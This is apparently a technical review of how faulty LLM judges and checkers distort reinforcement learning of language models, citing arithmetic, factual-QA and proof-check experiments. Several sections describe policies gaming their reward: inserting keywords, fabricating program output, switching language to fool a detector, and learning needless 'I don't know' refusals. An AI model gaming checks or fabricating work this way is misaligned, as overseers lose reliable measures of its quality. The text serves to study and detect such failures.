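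The guarantee assumes that the learner can measure how well any hypothesis fits a given critique, and that the true hypothesis fits the critiques at least as well on average as any other. Because the second assumption concerns only the average, individual critiques can contradict one another. Suppose the critic's remark about each digit is right 80% of the time, with independent errors on each call. A learner that permanently rules out a digit after one complaint will discard a correct digit 20% of the time when it tries one. If it instead tries each digit five times and follows the majority of the remarks, it will reject a correct digit only about 6% of the time.

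If the critic rejects the right digit on every call, the second assumption fails, and a false hypothesis fits the critiques better than the true one. The first assumption can also fail, because another LLM usually has to decide whether a hypothesis fits a critique. This happened when GPT-4 invented graph connections, so its critiques did not match the task. A learner that trusted them would have become more certain of a wrong answer with every round.

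## When the judge is consistently wrong

Persistent errors harm training more than equally frequent random errors, because the policy can learn to produce whatever earns the undeserved reward. Suppose a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, and two judges each accept every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. One judge picks that 10% at random. The other accepts exactly the wrong answers that contain a stock phrase, which the policy initially uses in a tenth of its answers. Both judges start with a J of 0.9.

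The random judge gives a wrong answer an average reward of 0.1 however the policy words it, so the policy can increase its reward only by answering correctly. The other judge gives an answer 1 if it contains the phrase and 0.2 on average if it doesn't, and using the phrase is much easier than learning the subject. As the share of answers containing the phrase rises from 10% to 50% to 100%, J falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0. At 100%, every answer passes, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

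### Slower learning, a plateau or a collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors like this to an otherwise correct checker. They trained two small models to add and subtract long decimal numbers. A program supplied every right answer, so the researchers could give the models faulty verdicts and still track their true accuracy. Before training, the models got 21% and 16% of problems right. The table shows their accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

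| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a keyword that goes with ordinary working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
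| Accepts anything with a keyword that goes with computer code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Consistent false negatives did little damage here because the policy stopped using the rejected format and then received correct verdicts. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen3 switched to Chinese, and OLMo3 found a way of writing that the language detector misclassified.

Consistent false positives had the opposite effect, because the policy learned to produce them. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, almost every response passed by about step 50, and accuracy stopped rising. The two keywords led to different results because the models also changed how they answered. With one keyword they still worked through the sum, while with the other they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

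Egashira and colleagues use a pattern's *conditional advantage* to predict which of the checker's errors are dangerous. This is the average advantage that responses containing the pattern would get from a correct checker, so it is positive if the pattern tends to accompany right answers. They trained OLMo3 about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase that the checker always accepted. Four of these runs illustrate the result.

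| Responses containing the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that accompanied right answers spread along with them and caused a plateau. A phrase that accompanied wrong answers ruined the policy if it was common and faded if it was rare. A likely reason the rare phrase faded is that right answers also earn the full reward every time. If they start out much more common than the phrase, they spread faster and displace it.

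The damage also depends on how consistently the checker rewards the error. When it accepted the code keyword only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the keyword and learned almost normally. Working out the sum soon earns a reward more often than the keyword does, since Qwen3 was already right 53% of the time before training at a sampling temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.

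Taking a majority vote over repeated calls can make a judge's consistent errors more frequent. If a judge wrongly accepts some pattern on 80% of calls, a majority of five independent calls accepts it 94% of the time, so a model trained on the majority verdict is rewarded for the pattern more often.

The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the policy's final accuracy. In one test, the researchers restricted the accepted near misses to overestimates alone or underestimates alone. The checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the policy finished with lower accuracy, probably because the verdicts pushed it in one direction.

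All these results come from a single arithmetic task with errors that the researchers planted. The results are fairly solid within that task, since the pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

Policies also find errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an LLM judge that approved a stock opening, which came to make up 94% of the policy's outputs. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into responses containing no mathematics. Retraining that judge on the known exploits prevented such collapses, but a new search still found inputs that it wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. When researchers planted eight biases in a judge, policies exploited six after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer to find those less closely tied to the task.

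### How accurate a judge has to be

The accuracy thresholds that Gupta and Joshi cite, harmful at 81% or below and helpful at 92% or above, come from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). *VerifyBench* tests judges that compare an answer with a reference answer. Its standard set has 2,000 answers, half of them correct, and its harder set has 1,000 on which strong models disagreed. Yan, Jiang and colleagues used five judges to train one policy, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics.

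| Judge | Accuracy, standard set | Standard set, no reference answer | Accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 55.4% | 33.9% |
| Rule-based checker | 67.0% | not applicable | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | not reported | 84.3% |

Yan and colleagues report significant gains with Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B and say only that weaker judges "may even degrade" the policy. They tested no judge between 81% and 92%, so the turning point could be anywhere in that range, and it could differ for another policy or subject.

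Accuracy also depends heavily on the test. Qwen3-4B is 92% accurate on the standard set, 72% on the hard one, and 74% on the standard set if it doesn't see the reference answer. The 92% figure therefore doesn't apply to a judge that grades essays without a reference. The rule-based checker's average is also misleading, because the checker is 86% accurate on numerical answers but close to guessing on multiple-choice and text answers, which matter less in mathematics training.

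On a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus one, which gives the five judges values from 0.22 to 0.90. Because all five values are positive, random errors alone should only have slowed learning. Any real decline would therefore suggest consistent errors, though the experiment didn't examine which errors the policy learned to exploit.

### How twelve verdicts removed a category

False negatives were mostly harmless in the arithmetic experiment, but they can be very harmful when the policy cannot work around them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, showed this in 814 training runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The policy reads a short factual question and either answers it from memory or says "I don't know". The reward is 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering gives a higher average reward only if the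 judge is more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

The judges were open models of similar size to the policies. Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability was above a cut-off. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the cut-off. At the strictest setting, the judge accepted only about 35% of answers.

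A judge this strict must also reject some right answers. About 83% of Llama's answers to one set of training questions were right. If the judge accepts 37% of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − 0.37/0.83, or 55%, of the right ones, even if it accepts no wrong ones. The harm depends on which right answers it rejects. Qwen3.5-9B gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected the answer because the cut-off was 98%.

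Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. Before training, Llama had also correctly named 187 other former-state capitals, such as those of Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of these, but for only 1% of the present-day capitals it had named correctly before. It could still name most of the capitals, giving the right one for 94% of the questions it had refused when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

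To test whether the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a program that copied a judge's rejections, then changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. In the lenient version, the program accepted about as many answers as a correct answer key would. The table shows how many of the known former-state capitals the policy refused afterwards.

| Former-state training answers rejected | Llama, lenient | Llama, strict | Qwen2.5, strict |
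|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 5% | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | not tested | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | not tested | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 90% | 97% | 76% |

The rise in refusals from 5% to 90% is convincing evidence that rejecting the answers causes refusals. Refusals were 0%, 1% and 13% of the capitals in the three runs with all twelve answers accepted, and 79%, 93% and 100% in the three with all twelve rejected. Strictness contributes too, since Llama lost 31% of the capitals with the strict program even when the program accepted all twelve answers.

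In the arithmetic task, the policy could avoid a false negative by changing its format and still earn 1, but here it can't change which country the question is about. If the judge rejects eleven of twelve right answers about former states, answering such a question earns about 0.08 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.5. The policy learns a simple rule for the whole category that is stricter than the judge's verdicts. One strict judge rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right, and the policy trained with it refused 89%. For present-day capitals, the judge rejected 46% and the policy refused only 5%.

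Errors without a visible pattern did not spread in this way. When a judge accepted a particular wrong answer, the policy often memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The judge's knowledge hardly carried over either. Policies trained with a correct answer key chose which new questions to answer no better than untrained policies that sampled 32 answers per question and abstained when those disagreed.

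The test used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, short factual questions and a strong KL penalty. Yue and Vance found a similar loss on questions asking which country a place is in, so the loss is not unique to former states. Whether categories disappear in open-ended writing is unknown.

### Why a jury and the usual figures missed it

A majority vote of five different judges caused nearly the same loss. At the strict cut-off, the jury rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the policies refused 85% (Qwen2.5) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. The jury was better than its individual members at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the judges' errors were correlated, as they often are in panels, including their errors on former states. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the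 time.

The developer would not have found the problem with the usual measurements. At the same rate of abstention, policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, and policies trained with random rejections withheld 26.6. The strict judges had changed which questions the policies refused but had barely affected how many.

An average can also almost completely hide the loss of a small category. Llama's regular test had 750 questions, including only 11 about former-state capitals that it could answer correctly. Refusing all 11 lowers overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between runs. In the lenient experiment, the policies that had lost the category even abstained slightly less overall (6% of questions) than those that had kept it (8%).

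### Using agreement as the reward

A developer can also replace the judge with a reward for agreement among the policy's own answers. The policy answers each question several times, the most common answer is used as the label, and each response that matches it gets a reward of 1.

Using the most common answer as the label can work even if most of the labels are wrong. Suppose the question is how many days there are from 3 March to 18 April, and ten responses give 45, 45, 46, 47, 44, 40, 15, 48, 52 and 31. The label is 45, but the right answer is 46. The two responses of 45 therefore earn a reward when they shouldn't, and the response of 46 earns nothing when it should. The other seven are wrong and correctly earn nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are right.

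In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. A reward can be wrong only when the label is wrong, so about 13% of the responses to the 63% of questions with wrong labels (0.08/0.63) must have received a wrong reward. The other 87% were scattered wrong answers that didn't match the label.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because every positive reward goes to a wrong answer whenever the label is wrong. If training raises the number of responses that answer 45 from two to seven, and one still answers 46, only two of the ten rewards are right, even though the label hasn't changed.

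Training on agreement makes the policy give its most common answer most of the time. If the policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, it can improve a great deal. If it is right 10% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, it will probably stop giving the right answer altogether. Early gains can be large; Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on a set of competition problems.

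The gains don't last in longer training on large datasets. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which every reward based on the policy's own agreement or confidence eventually led to collapse, and even the most stable setups lasted only about 1,000 steps. When the reward was a majority vote, the share of correct rewards in one run fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. In another experiment, the share of correct responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. A policy can reach perfect agreement without solving anything by giving the same answer every time, so this reward contains a consistent error from the start.

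### Rewarding only the answers that pass a proof check

One remedy is to let the vote propose an answer and have something more reliable decide whether to reward it. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, do this for mathematics with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs:

1. The policy answers a problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. Other software translates the problem and the candidate into Lean's formal language and tries to prove that the candidate is right.
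3. If Lean accepts the proof, every response that gave the candidate earns 1 and the others earn 0.
4. If there is no accepted proof, the responses get a fallback reward that adds up to zero across the group.

A proof can fail because of the translation or the proof search, even when the answer is right. The fallback therefore gives the policy something to learn from without rewarding the candidate. It lowers the candidate's reward slightly and ranks the remaining responses by how many of the others they agree with. Suppose the answer is 12 in four responses, 15 in two, 9 in one and 7 in one. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantage is +1.46 for responses with 15, −1.37 for those with 9 or 7, and only −0.04 for those with 12. The fallback here mainly promotes the second most common answer, which may also be wrong.

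The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks, including some for programming and general knowledge.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Correct labels | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |
| LLM judge | 34.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Proof check, otherwise the majority | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
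| Proof check, otherwise nothing | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| JURY-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL used no correct labels but did about as well as training on them. Its accuracy rose steadily during training, while rewarding confidence led to collapse and majority voting gave noisy results.

Chen and colleagues point out that the proof check did worse than plain majority voting when unproved majorities also earned a reward. But by the paper's formula, that version rewards the same responses as majority voting, because the majority answer earns 1 whether or not there is a proof. The difference of up to 7.3 points must come from chance or from something else in the set-up. JURY-RL's advantage over majority voting is only 0.9 to 2.8 points, so confirming it requires more runs.

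The proof check also accepts some wrong answers. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% of those an LLM judge accepted. Lean checks proofs very reliably, but the statement it checks may not match the original problem. The method also works only where a program can check a proof, which rules out summaries and essays.

### When a policy can safely grade itself

Yue and Vance got good results by using agreement among sampled answers, without any proofs. Before training began, they sampled 32 answers to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, the shared answer became the label. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On a scale from 0 to 100, the resulting policies scored 0.2 points below those trained with a correct answer key (95% interval: 1.1 below to 0.7 above). They refused questions on only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals they had known,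 and none of the 18 runs collapsed.

Several differences could explain why this worked when other majority-vote training collapsed. The labels stayed fixed, so the policy could not change them by agreeing with itself more. The policy learned to abstain on questions without a clear majority instead of reinforcing a weak guess. The runs lasted only 120 steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The task was also easier, because the policy only had to learn when to trust an answer it could already give, not how to solve new problems.

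The method still failed where the policy was consistently overconfident. For Qwen2.5 on one of the three question sets, an answer had to appear in 29 of 32 samples before it was right even half the time. With the threshold at 20, the policy learned to answer too many questions and scored 3.4 points below a policy trained on the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 removed the gap, but finding the right threshold requires some questions with known answers.

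### What to measure during training

A developer can't detect a judge's consistent error from the policy's reward, because the reward rises when the policy exploits the error. The developer needs to check the policy's current outputs with a second measure of quality, which can come from people, a program or a stronger judge with access to reference answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, so error rates measured before training can soon be out of date. In the arithmetic experiment, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% in about 50 steps, so checking only at the end of training is too late.

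These checks don't have to be large. If a person examines 59 randomly chosen outputs that the judge accepted and finds none wrong, probably fewer than 5% of all accepted outputs are wrong. The developer should also examine rejected outputs, since a sample of accepted ones can't reveal false negatives. If the training reward rises while accuracy on the checked outputs stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the judge.

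Results by category can reveal losses that don't show in the average. Before training, the developer can collect the answers that the untrained policy gives almost every time, show them to the judge, and count how many it rejects in each category. This needs no labels, because most such answers are right. In the experiment by Yue and Vance, the strict judges rejected 75% of such answers about former states, compared with 39% to 46% overall. After training, the developer can count refusals in the same categories.

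The categories have to be narrow enough to show where the problem is. Questions about capitals as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of ten question types, because most concerned familiar countries. A developer who looked only at that overall rate would have missed the problem with former states.

A small trusted sample can also help correct the policy. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. The policy usually kept producing the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct working. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, obtaining labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse in majority-vote training when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

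Trusted labels need checking too. On one question set, the answer key used by Yue and Vance marked 37% to 39% of correct answers as wrong because their wording wasn't on its short list of accepted answers. Llama then refused 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen2.5 runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.
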